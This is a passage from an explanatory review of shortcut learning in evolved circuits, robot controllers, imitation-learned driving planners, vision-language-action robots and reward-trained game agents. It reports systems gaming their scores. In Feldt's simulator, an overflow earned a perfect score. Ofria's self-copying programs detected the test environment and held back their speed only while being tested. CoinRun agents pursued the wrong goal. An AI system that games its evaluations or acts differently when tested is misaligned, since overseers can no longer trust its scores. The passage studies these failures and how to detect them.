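Thompson proposed varying the conditions during evolution by scoring every candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and run at different supply voltages. Only a circuit that worked on all of them could score well. He later called such an apparatus the Evolvatron. Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, returned to the two-tone task with robustness as an explicit aim.

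*Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) describes an experiment without that precaution. The researchers evolved a circuit on a modern chip to produce pulses at a chosen frequency, and scored it only on the number of pulses in one second. The best circuit reached the maximum score, but its pulses were unevenly spaced, and in repeated measurements the frequency was off by as much as 100 Hz. When they loaded the circuit onto three other chips of the same model, two gave no output and the third pulsed at around 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. The circuit recovered once the chip cooled.

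Whitley and colleagues had also loaded a simple hand-made oscillator onto four chips, and its frequency varied by only about 6% between them. Modest differences between chips seem to have been enough to stop the evolved design completely, though this compares only two circuits.

### Jakobi's minimal simulations

Nick Jakobi, also at Sussex, worked on the same problem for robots. Evolving a controller on a physical robot is slow, so researchers prefer to do it in simulation. The controller then often fails on the real robot because it depends on something true only of the simulation. The usual remedy was to make simulations more accurate. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, argued that a crude simulation would be enough if the controller could not exploit its inaccuracies.

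His method has three steps:

1. Decide which interactions between the robot and the world the controller is supposed to use, and model those. Jakobi calls them the base set.
2. Vary everything else in the simulation at random from one trial to the next, widely enough that no controller can score reliably by depending on it.
3. Vary the base set too, but only slightly, so that the controller has to tolerate the difference between the model and the real robot.

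The variation has to come between trials. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and two colleagues had added extra noise to a simulation, at the same level in every trial. Because the noise was always there, controllers evolved to use it like any other regularity, and they failed badly on the real robot, which was less noisy.

Jakobi's first test used a Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 cm across with infrared sensors. The robot had to drive down a corridor, pass a lamp on one side, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. His simulation replaced the T-junction with two separate straight corridors. The simulated robot drove along the first and was then moved instantly to the middle of the second, facing the wall. This was realistic in front of the robot, but behind it was a wall where a real junction has an opening. So he made the sensor readings from that wall arbitrary, sometimes high, sometimes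 low, sometimes random.

This works because of how the controllers were scored. A controller's fitness was its average score over ten trials, and each trial's score was the distance travelled plus 100 points for the correct turn. If a controller used the wall behind it and therefore turned correctly in only seven of the ten trials, it would average 70 bonus points, against 100 for a controller that ignored the wall and remembered the lamp. Selection then removes the first controller, even though nobody has told the program that the wall is irrelevant.

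The evolved network, with ten artificial neurons, made the correct turn in all 60 trials on the real robot. Twenty of those trials were in a corridor 11 cm wide, although the narrowest in the simulation had been 13 cm. Evolving the network in simulation took about four hours on a workstation, whereas running all the trials evolution needed on a real robot would have taken over 17 months.

In the second test, a camera robot hanging from a frame over a black arena had to approach a white paper triangle and avoid a white square. Other researchers at Sussex had already evolved controllers for this task on the real robot. These succeeded about 80% of the time under certain lighting but failed if someone opened the blinds on a sunny day. They failed completely under what the laboratory called the disco lights, a set of lamps flashing at different rates.

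In Jakobi's simulation, a camera pixel that fell on a black wall returned a brightness from 0 to 13, and one that fell on a white shape returned 14 or 15. The way values were generated within those ranges changed from trial to trial. Pixels that fell on the floor or ceiling could return any value. A controller could therefore rely on very little except that white was brighter than black on the walls. Under the full disco lights, the evolved controller reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials when it was on the right and 97 of 100 when it was on the left. One of the five failures happened when Jakobi's body blocked the lamps while he was polishing the rails.

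This is good evidence that the controller did not depend on the lighting, but much weaker evidence that it recognised triangles. The network read eight pixels, started from the same four positions as in simulation, and only had to tell one triangle from one square. Any difference between those two shapes would have been enough, and Jakobi reports no trials with other shapes.

The method also has drawbacks. The type of network that had worked on the real robot never evolved reliably under so much variation, so Jakobi had to switch to another. He warns that the hardest step is listing the features the controller should not use, because many are side effects of how the programmer wrote the simulation. If the programmer overlooks one, it stays constant in every trial, as the temperature did in Thompson's laboratory.

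### How people noticed

Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people who ran them. Many of the accounts involve a fault in a simulator or a test, and three of them show how such faults are discovered.

In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. An aircraft hooks a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums that slow the cable. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but almost at once it returned nearly perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers. He became suspicious, found no error in the evolutionary program, and turned to the physics simulator. The winning programs braked so hard that the force overflowed the space reserved for the number and could come out as zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, and the program received a perfect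 score.

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve networks that could learn, within a lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. They changed the edible objects every generation so that networks could not inherit the answer. High-scoring networks evolved, but they had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs, including those needed to tell the objects apart. The experimenters had alternated food and poison, so a network only had to do the opposite of whatever had last been rewarded. Randomising the order solved the problem.

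In the third case, the test conditions differed from normal ones. Charles Ofria studied small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate, and he wanted to keep them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady at first, then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving programs stopped copying when they received them. Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. That helped, but programs evolved that used their speed-up only some of the time, so a fraction of them passed the test and copied faster afterwards. Ofria eventually dropped the separate test and tracked copying rates in the population itself.

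In all three cases, the score or test result looked fine. The fault showed up in something the designers had not set up as a check: how quickly the solutions appeared, how small the networks were, or a population trend that should not have been there. An exploit that took a plausible number of generations and produced a network of ordinary size might well have gone unnoticed.

The collection doesn't show how common such exploits are. The organisers asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90, and printed 32 of the best. Nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened or in which an oddity went unnoticed. Thompson's circuit likewise came from one run on one chip. Cases like these show in detail how a search can settle on an unintended cue, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

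### Mayflies on asphalt

Natural selection has the same limitation, because it can only favour cues that worked in past environments. When the environment changes quickly, a cue that used to guide animals well can lead them to harm, which biologists call an evolutionary trap.

Mayflies spend most of their lives as larvae in water. The winged adults live for a day or so and must find water to lay their eggs in. They find it by detecting polarisation, because light reflected from a water surface vibrates mostly horizontally. For most of their history few other large surfaces reflected light this way, but smooth dark asphalt also does.

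György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics watched mayflies swarm, mate and lay eggs on dry roads near a stream in Hungary (*Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs en Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?*, 1998). Eggs laid on the roads dry out and die. To find out what attracted the insects, they laid sheets of different materials on the ground and compared how many mayflies came to each. Shiny black plastic, which polarises reflected light strongly and horizontally, drew large numbers. Shiny white plastic and aluminium foil drew very few, so shininess alone was not the cue. Darker, smoother stretches of road also polarised light more strongly and attracted more mayflies.

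## Controllers trained to imitate: what experiments show

Natural selection and evolutionary search select designs by their results, whereas behavioural cloning trains a controller to match an expert's recorded actions. This makes the traces that the expert's own actions leave in the recording especially useful as cues.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. A network learns to drive from video of the road and the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. The lamp predicts braking almost perfectly, so a network that brakes when the lamp is on has a low error. On the road, this network never starts braking, because it brakes only if the lamp is on and the lamp comes on only if it brakes. If the same network is trained with the dashboard hidden, it has to predict braking from the road, and it learns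 to stop for pedestrians.

This is called causal confusion, or causal misidentification. In a recording, the correlation arises because the expert's last action affects the current image and usually resembles the expert's current action, since drivers rarely change what they are doing from one frame to the next. Once the network drives, the lamp shows the network's own last action instead of the expert's, so it carries no information about what an expert would do. Tests on held-out recordings can't reveal the problem, because the expert was driving in those too.

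### A rule that is right 98% of the time and never brakes

Suppose an expert driver either brakes or doesn't in each frame, and repeats the previous frame's action in 98% of frames. A controller that copies the expert's last action errs in 2% of recorded frames, so it scores better than one that looks at the road and errs in 5%. But the copying controller errs in exactly the frames where the expert starts or stops braking. When it drives the car, it copies its own last action, so if it sets off without braking, it never brakes. The controller that looks at the road brakes in about 19 of every 20 frames that call for it, which is enough to stop the car as long as the misses are scattered.

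Giving the network both inputs doesn't help. Suppose that the last action was not to brake, and the view of the road indicates braking. If the vision rule's errors are unrelated to whether the expert is changing action, the probability that the expert brakes now is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.95}{0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.28.$$

Not braking is still the better guess, so the rule with the lowest possible error on the recordings ignores the road. It would use the road only if the vision rule erred in fewer than 2% of frames. At twice the frame rate, the expert changes action in only about 1% of frames, so the vision rule would need an error rate below about 1%. D'Amour and colleagues would call this a structural conflict, because the best score requires the shortcut.

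### More information, worse control

De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in five standard control tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the "confounded" version of each task, the network's input also included the previous action, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a small digit on the screen in the games. In the "original" version, random noise replaced the extra number, and the screen had no digit. The networks for both versions had the same design and learned from the same demonstrations.

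All the networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the networks in the original version approached the expert's score. Those in the confounded version needed many more demonstrations to reach that score, or never reached it. In Pong, the network given the digit had the lower held-out error and the lower game score, so choosing between the networks by held-out error would have selected the one that played worse.

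The experimenters planted that digit on purpose, but *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019) provides a case where nobody planted a cue. Wang and colleagues trained driving networks on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the expert. Every 30 seconds they disturbed the expert's actions so that the recordings would include recoveries from mistakes. They then tested the networks at eight new locations, with ten runs of about ten minutes at each, and the game's driver took over whenever a car was stuck for 30 seconds. De Haan and colleagues reprint one of the paper's comparisons, between two networks of the same design that saw the road from above, one of which also received the car's recent path.

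| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Average distance between interventions | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity here is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the expert's action. The two values correspond to typical probabilities of about 43% with history and 37% without. The network with history predicted the expert better but drove little more than half as far between interventions.

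De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion, and cite two other driving projects in which adding history made the driving worse. The table shows the symptom, although the collision counts varied so much that their ranges overlap. It does not measure how much the controller relies on the history, which would require changing only the history.

Information about the car's own motion can lower or raise a planner's score, depending on how the planner is trained. *DriveMLP* (2026) compares planners with and without this information on nuPlan, a planning benchmark made from recorded driving. Adding it lowered the score of a cloned transformer, a common type of large network, from 61.25 to 54.76, and that of a smaller cloned network from 54.90 to 53.64. But when the same small network learned by reward, driving in a simulator, the information raised its score from 78.79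 to 90.38. The paper's explanation is that cloning picks up spurious correlations in the motion data, whereas a network that drives during training learns the effects of its own actions. The scores fit this explanation, but the comparison doesn't show which correlations were responsible.

### Finding the real causes by experiment

De Haan and colleagues also proposed a remedy. They train a controller for every possible answer to the question of which inputs the expert was using, then find out by experiment which controller works. With n inputs, each of which either is or isn't a cause, there are 2ⁿ possible answers. A list G of n ones and zeros represents each answer, and a single network f serves for all of them:

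$$\pi_G(x) = f(x \odot G,\ G).$$

The product x ⊙ G sets an input to zero wherever the matching entry of G is zero. During training, G changes at random, so the network learns to predict the expert's action from any subset of the inputs. For the braking car, one G would hide the lamp and another would hide the road.

The correct G can't be identified from the recordings alone, because the lamp predicts braking so well. The method therefore uses one of two kinds of intervention. In policy execution, the controller acts with some choice of G and the experimenters record the total reward. In expert queries, they collect situations in which controllers using different choices of G disagree most and ask the expert what to do. When n is 30, there are over a billion possible choices of G, too many to test. So the method assumes that each input raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount, estimates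 these amounts by linear regression, and tries promising combinations more often.

In MountainCar and Hopper, a few dozen trial runs recovered most of the lost reward, and the method selected the true causes and left out the previous action. For the games, a separate network first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. On Pong and UpNDown, the method's controller then did as well as one trained on the same kind of compressed input but without the digit on the screen. On Enduro the method helped, but its controller still did worse than the one trained without the digit. As a check in Pong, the researchers replaced the numbers that the method had labelled irrelevant and redrew the screen. The digit changed, but the ball and paddles stayed in place.

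The remedy has several drawbacks. Compressing the screens lowered the scores even without the digit, and expert queries didn't work in the games at all. Policy execution needs a reward signal, which cloning doesn't, and a safe place to run controllers that may never brake. The inputs also have to be separable. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's inputs so that each number contained a little of every original input, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy execution and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. They tested the remedy only in simple artificial settings.

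A simpler approach, which Bansal and colleagues had used for driving, is to train with the inputs that reveal past actions randomly hidden. When de Haan and colleagues compared the two methods, random hiding helped in MountainCar, Hopper and UpNDown, but mostly less than the search did.

Finding the causes from the recordings alone would be even less work. De Haan and colleagues tried this in MountainCar by estimating how much information each input adds about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. The estimates were 0.013 and 0.019 bits for the two real causes and 0.027 bits for the irrelevant input. The irrelevant input was the previous action itself, so its true value is zero, and the error in its estimate was larger than the estimate for either real cause. The physics of the task determines the current state from the previous one, so the current state adds almost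 no information for a statistical method to detect.

Stronger assumptions can make recordings sufficient for some related problems. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) consider hidden disturbances that affect both the recorded action and the situations around it. In their example, airline experts set a profit margin, but fluctuating costs that they don't know about also move the ticket price. Suppose that the disturbance simply adds to the action, and that disturbances k steps apart are independent. The history up to k steps ago, written h_{t−k}, is then related to the present situation but not to the present disturbance. The method looks for a controller π whose errors average zero given that older history:

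$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t - \pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\big] = 0.$$

Here a_t is the recorded action and h_t is the full history. Shao and colleagues treat causal confusion as a special case. The builder has to know k or an upper limit on it. The larger k is, the less information the older history gives about the present.

### Matching the human's path without a camera

Between 2022 and 2023, much research on end-to-end driving, in which a network turns sensor data directly into a planned path, used nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. Researchers compared planners in an open-loop test that measured how far the planned path was from the human driver's over the next three seconds, and how often the planned path hit something.

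In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) compared a small network that used no camera with camera-based planners. The network's input was 21 numbers giving the car's position and heading at four past moments, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 m, against 0.37 m for VAD-Base, the most accurate camera-based planner in the comparison. It collided in 0.19% of cases, against 0.14% for VAD-Base, a difference of only two or three cases out of 4,819.

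Two details of the benchmark made it a poor test of perception. The command came from the recording. "Left" meant that the human driver was more than two metres to the left three seconds later, so the input contained part of the answer. The collision check divided the road into half-metre squares, which were so coarse that it counted about 2% of the human drivers' paths as collisions although none had happened.

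In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with a finer grid. They removed the past positions from the camera-free network's input, because a human driver had produced them, and added a measure of how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road. They also altered the inputs of VAD-Base.

| Planner | Path error | Collisions | Road-edge crossings |
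|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Camera-free network | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD (cameras and own motion) | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD-Base (cameras and own motion) | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD-Base with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD-Base with its speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |

The camera-free network matched the others on the two established measures but left the road more often. It could match them because 73.9% of the data was straight driving, in which the car mostly has to continue as before.

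Given blank images, VAD-Base could no longer detect objects, yet its path error rose by only 9 cm. Collisions and road-edge crossings increased by half or more, so Li and colleagues' description of its planning as largely unaffected is fair only for the path error. The plan also changed greatly when they altered the speed reading, which they consider a safety risk. Some of that change is correct, since a car going half as fast should have a shorter path, so the small effect of blank images on path error is better evidence of a shortcut.

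A planner could even score worse on the benchmark after learning to perceive the road. When Li and colleagues trained a simple planner of their own to recognise the road map as well, its path error rose from 0.55 m to 0.96 m. Its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, but turns made up only 13% of the test scenes.

### Harder benchmarks

Newer benchmarks prevent the simplest version of this shortcut. NAVSIM leaves out scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction, and it doesn't score four-second plans by their distance from the human's path. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) lists scores of 66.4 out of 100 for a camera-free network that uses the car's motion and a command, 93.7 for DrivoR (a leading camera-based planner), and 94.8 for a human driver.

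They then tested a richer substitute for the camera. They stored DrivoR's internal description of what the cameras had seen at each place on earlier drives in the training data. At test time, a modified DrivoR received up to ten of these memories from within 20 metres instead of images of the scene. The memories could convey the road layout and how busy a place usually was, but not where the other cars were at that moment or whether the light was red. The modified network scored 91.1, compared with 72.9 for DrivoR without cameras or memories.

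Löwens and colleagues looked at how a network could avoid collisions with cars it couldn't see. It drove more cautiously where dense traffic was likely. In most of the stops they examined at red lights or crossings, the car was already braking when the test began, and the network only had to continue. Over four seconds this is often enough. The result shows that a planner can get a high NAVSIM score without reacting to the traffic around it. It doesn't show that the original DrivoR ignores traffic, because they had retrained the modified version to work from memories. Tests that edit one object in a scene are better suited to that question.

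The result was much the same in the second version of NAVSIM, where other cars react and the planner must also start from slightly different positions. Memory was a far worse substitute in two closed-loop tests, RealEngine and Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive consists of 220 routes in a simulator, and the car's motion at the start of a route provides no useful information. Other closed-loop tests rebuild recorded real-world scenes and render them along the path the controller actually takes. *Lao Siji* (2026) uses three of these tests (AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey), although in its AlpaSim tests the other road users still replay their recorded movements.

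Closed-loop testing doesn't remove every shortcut. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) cites a finding that planners given a target point on the route learn to steer towards it, so their steering can suggest that they perceive the road better than they do. The paper also notes that HUGSIM's score is still based on the planned path rather than the path driven.

### Robots that take the task from the scene

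A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot or vehicle motion. In many robot recordings the instruction is redundant, because each scene appears with only one task. *LangForce* (2026) trained a VLA without instructions, and it succeeded in 44.6% of runs across 24 tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them.

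Robots given a new instruction in a familiar scene often carry out the old task. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tested this by removing from the scene the objects the robots had handled in training. The robots' instruction-following score rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, which is direct evidence that the familiar objects had been drawing them away from the ones named in the instruction.

Xing and colleagues, who traced this behaviour to fragmented data in the Open X-Embodiment pool, also produced it under controlled conditions. Each of their training sets had two parts, each pairing one range of camera viewpoints with one set of object positions. In the tests, they swapped the pairings. Across training sets, they varied the width of each viewpoint range, the distance between the two ranges, the number of object positions per part (one to five), and whether the two sets of positions were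 separate or interleaved. They trained two controllers from scratch, the vision-only Diffusion Policy and a small VLA called MiniVLA, and further trained π₀, which had already learned from large robot datasets.

More variety within each part and less distance between the parts reduced reliance on the shortcut. With little variety or a large distance, the robots failed every swapped test, and π₀'s earlier training didn't prevent this. As conditions improved, the robots first stopped going to the wrong place and only later began completing the right task. The one exception was that extra object positions didn't help Diffusion Policy, probably because it receives no instructions.

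Variety helps only if it is independent of the task. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but tied each viewpoint to a single task, MiniVLA's success in the swapped tests dropped to zero.

Xing and colleagues also found a way to repair the real robot whose task had depended on camera position. They added recordings of a third object, taken from both camera positions. Success in the swapped tests rose from 20% to 75%, and a 0-to-1 shortcut score, which people assigned by watching the robot, fell from 0.6 to 0. The new recordings didn't include the swapped combinations, but showing the robot that camera position and task could vary separately was enough. Computer-generated images of each scene from the other viewpoint helped less, with 55% success and a shortcut score of 0.15. The experiments were small, and Xing and colleagues say they haven't identified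 which shortcuts controllers learn from the whole pool.

The teacher can also point out what matters. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person showing a robot how to make coffee with a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to reach for the spot beside the bowl, and then fail when the bowl is gone. In the paper's method, the teacher attaches markers to the relevant objects and describes the task aloud, and the training procedure uses both to filter out the rest of the image. After training, the robot needs neither the markers nor the description. Teaching a task this way took people less time in total because they needed to give fewer demonstrations.

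### Hiding the visual cue during training

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tried to remove the shortcut without new recordings. Their method, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier during training. The classifier learns to identify the task from the network's visual features alone, while a reversed training signal changes those features to make the classifier less accurate. The features that reveal the task therefore keep shifting, and the instruction becomes the more consistent indicator of which task to do. A weight w sets the strength of the reversed signal relative to the ordinary training on actions.

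The experiment used two simulated tasks from Xing and colleagues' set-up, each with its own camera viewpoint, and then paired each task with the other's viewpoint. A run counted as using the shortcut if the gripper was nearer to the other task's bowl when it first closed. The table gives averages over three random seeds, before and after scrubbing.

| Model | Success, crossed | Shortcut, crossed | Success, familiar pairings |
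|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% | 37% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π₀ | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π₀.₅ | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

The "before" figures show that the training data alone don't determine whether a controller learns the shortcut. Trained on the same recordings, π₀ followed the viewpoint almost every time, while SmolVLA never did. SmolVLA-V1 differs from SmolVLA only in the vision-language model it is built on, and its shortcut rate had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points between seeds. Although SmolVLA avoided the shortcut, it at first succeeded at the task in only 10% of crossed runs.

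Scrubbing worked well on all the models except π₀.₅, a successor to π₀. In one of its three seeds, π₀.₅ still followed the shortcut in about 90% of crossed runs, and its success on familiar pairings fell by 21 points. In a second simulator, where the background colour indicated the task, scrubbed π₀.₅ still followed the background in 39% of crossed runs, and its success on familiar pairings fell from 97% to 57%. On a real robot, where cup colour and a towel in the background indicated the task, scrubbing raised SmolVLA-V1's success in crossed tests from 0% to 100%, but this result comes from only one trained network per condition and twenty trials per configuration.

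The scrubbed networks still contained the visual cue, since probes trained afterwards could read the task from the visual features. Scrubbing had changed how the networks used that information, and explaining this change requires studying their internals. Gerigk and colleagues also tried penalising the networks directly for attending to the image. Their measure of language's influence rose above 90%, but π₀ still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed runs.

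The main practical difficulty is choosing w. Gerigk and colleagues chose it separately for each model and set-up, using the value that did best in crossed tests. But a builder who can run crossed tests already knows the cue, and could perhaps collect bridging recordings like Xing and colleagues' instead. Choosing w from the ordinary data is still an unsolved problem. The method also needs a task label for every recording, and nobody has yet reported how it performs with more than two tasks at a time.

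A controller can also rely on the instruction in a way its builder does not want. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the training data associated the word "red" with a downward movement. When the researchers put the red object at the top, the word still triggered the downward movement. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes such behaviour as retrieval, in which the instruction triggers a familiar movement and the network does not locate the named object. A network that had memorised one movement for each of two instructions might do well in Gerigk and colleagues' crossed tests, which changed the viewpoint or the background but left each task's movement much the same.

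## Controllers trained by reward: what experiments in games show

A controller trained by reward has no expert to copy, so it avoids the cause of causal confusion. It can still learn shortcuts, because any feature that always accompanies the reward in training can take the place of what the designer meant to reward.

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin gives a reward. The game's designers built it to measure how well controllers handle levels they were not trained on. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train a controller on some and test it on others.

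In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained controllers on levels where the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The controllers still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. This happened with every random seed the researchers tried.

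Measuring the failure requires a baseline, because a character on its way to the end often runs into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a controller trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for the paper's baseline controller. The difference may only mean that the trained controller was better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin as their baseline. Their controllers missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, so seeing the coin may have had some influence on their behavior.

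### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In CoinRun, the controller kept its skills in new situations but pursued the wrong goal. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. The controller competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. A controller can also fail because it no longer does anything sensible, as when the character walks into the first obstacle. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than such incompetence, because a capable controller can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes.

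"Goal" here describes behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues define it by comparing two explanations of a recorded run τ:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

p_agt is the probability of the run if the controller is optimising some reward function R, averaged over possible reward functions with weights η(R) that reflect how plausible each was beforehand. p_dev is the same average over rules d that don't optimise anything. A controller shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new situation and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average. These sums are impractical to compute for a game like CoinRun, so the researchers checked the definition in a small grid world.

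The same behaviour can also fit several goals. In the CoinRun training levels, a controller could earn full reward by moving right, by heading for the end wall or by going for the coin. In further tests, "move right" described the controllers' behaviour better than "move to the wall". Their networks had two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates future reward during training. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, and the critic's was tied to a location. Someone who inferred a controller's goal from its critic would therefore have been wrong about how it behaves.

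### What has to vary

The training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the controllers went for it far more reliably, and increasing that share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports an independent replication. The original failure occurred again, but training with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for a controller to handle coins anywhere in the level.

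In a maze game, the controller moved a mouse that had to find cheese, which in training was always in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained controllers with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. Until the region was quite large, these controllers still relied on the corner instead of the cheese, even though the cheese was often elsewhere. Hermann and colleagues' image classifiers similarly favoured an easy feature over a more accurate one.

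Sometimes the training reward doesn't determine which goal is right. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a controller for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. A designer who wanted it to reach lines would call this a failure, but the training reward was equally consistent with the goal of reaching yellow objects.

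A controller can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to the reward. In a maze with keys and chests, the controller was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the controller still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The extra keys earned nothing, and fetching them delayed the reward.

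### Pong: watching the opponent instead of the ball

In these experiments, the researchers arranged for the cue and the reward to coincide. The original Atari game Pong already had such a cue, which Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found by accident (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024). In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and scores a point when the other misses.

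The researchers were building controllers that people could read. These controllers received a list of the objects on the screen instead of pixels, and fixed formulas used the list to calculate relations such as distances and speeds. A small network learned to choose moves from these numbers, and the researchers then converted it into a decision tree, a branching series of simple comparisons. In the Pong position they examined, the tree chose its move by the vertical distance between the two paddles and seemed to largely ignore the ball.

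The explanation is that the computer opponent's paddle follows the height of the ball with a small delay, so a controller can estimate the ball's height from the paddle's. Delfosse and colleagues recorded both heights at every tenth frame over 100,000 frames of random play. They found a Pearson correlation of 99.6%, a Spearman rank correlation of 99.5%, and 96.4% on Kendall's, a stricter rank measure. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the steadier signal.

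To check, they hid the opponent's paddle but let the opponent play as before. The tree-based controllers fell to the level of random play, and so did ordinary controllers that learned from pixels. Attribution maps, which mark the parts of the input said to account for the output, had highlighted the ball and both paddles for the pixel-based controllers, making it look as if these controllers were attending to the right things.

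Because the input was a list, the researchers could simply delete the opponent from it and train new controllers. These could play both the ordinary game and the version with the hidden paddle. On the ordinary game they scored 17.5 on average, on a scale from −21 to 21, compared with 17.2 for controllers trained with the full list. The researchers had also removed some other inputs, such as colours, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deleting the opponent. Still, it suggests that a controller can score just as well without the shortcut. This is what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification, rather than a structural conflict.

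Changing the reward also kept controllers from relying on the opponent. An untrained controller plays Pong for about 2,200 steps on average before it wins a point, so the reward gives it little guidance at first. Delfosse and colleagues added a direct reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball.

### A missing paddle or an unfamiliar picture?

Hiding the paddle is not a conclusive test for the pixel-based controllers, because no training image had a paddle missing. They may have failed only because the input was unfamiliar.

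A second version of the game avoids most of this problem. The opponent stays visible, but its paddle stops moving whenever the ball is heading towards the controller's side. The paddle therefore no longer shows where the ball is when the controller has to return it. The opponent gains no advantage, and every object on the screen looks as it did in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores fell from 19 to −15 for controllers trained with DQN, a method that learns the value of each possible move. For those trained with PPO, which adjusts the choice of moves directly, scores fell from 18 to −15.

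This is strong evidence that the controllers relied on the opponent's position. A paddle far from the ball is still an unfamiliar combination, but the test requires one, as it did for the thermostats on a freezing day at noon. An even more direct test would move the paddle in a single recorded game state and compare the moves the controllers choose before and after.

Training by reward does not always produce this shortcut. Controllers trained with IMPALA, another reward-based method, scored 9 on the ordinary game and 6 with the still opponent, a difference within measurement uncertainty. But they were much weaker than the DQN and PPO controllers at ordinary Pong, so anyone choosing by the ordinary score would have rejected the controllers that coped best with the change.

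### Testing on easier games

The still opponent is one of the variations in HackAtari, a collection released by Blüml and colleagues that has more than 224 variations on at least 33 Atari games. HackAtari changes a game by overwriting values in the game's memory while it runs. Earlier tests often made games harder, so a lower score was hard to interpret, because a controller with a sound strategy might also do worse. HackAtari's variations mostly make games easier or change details that shouldn't matter.

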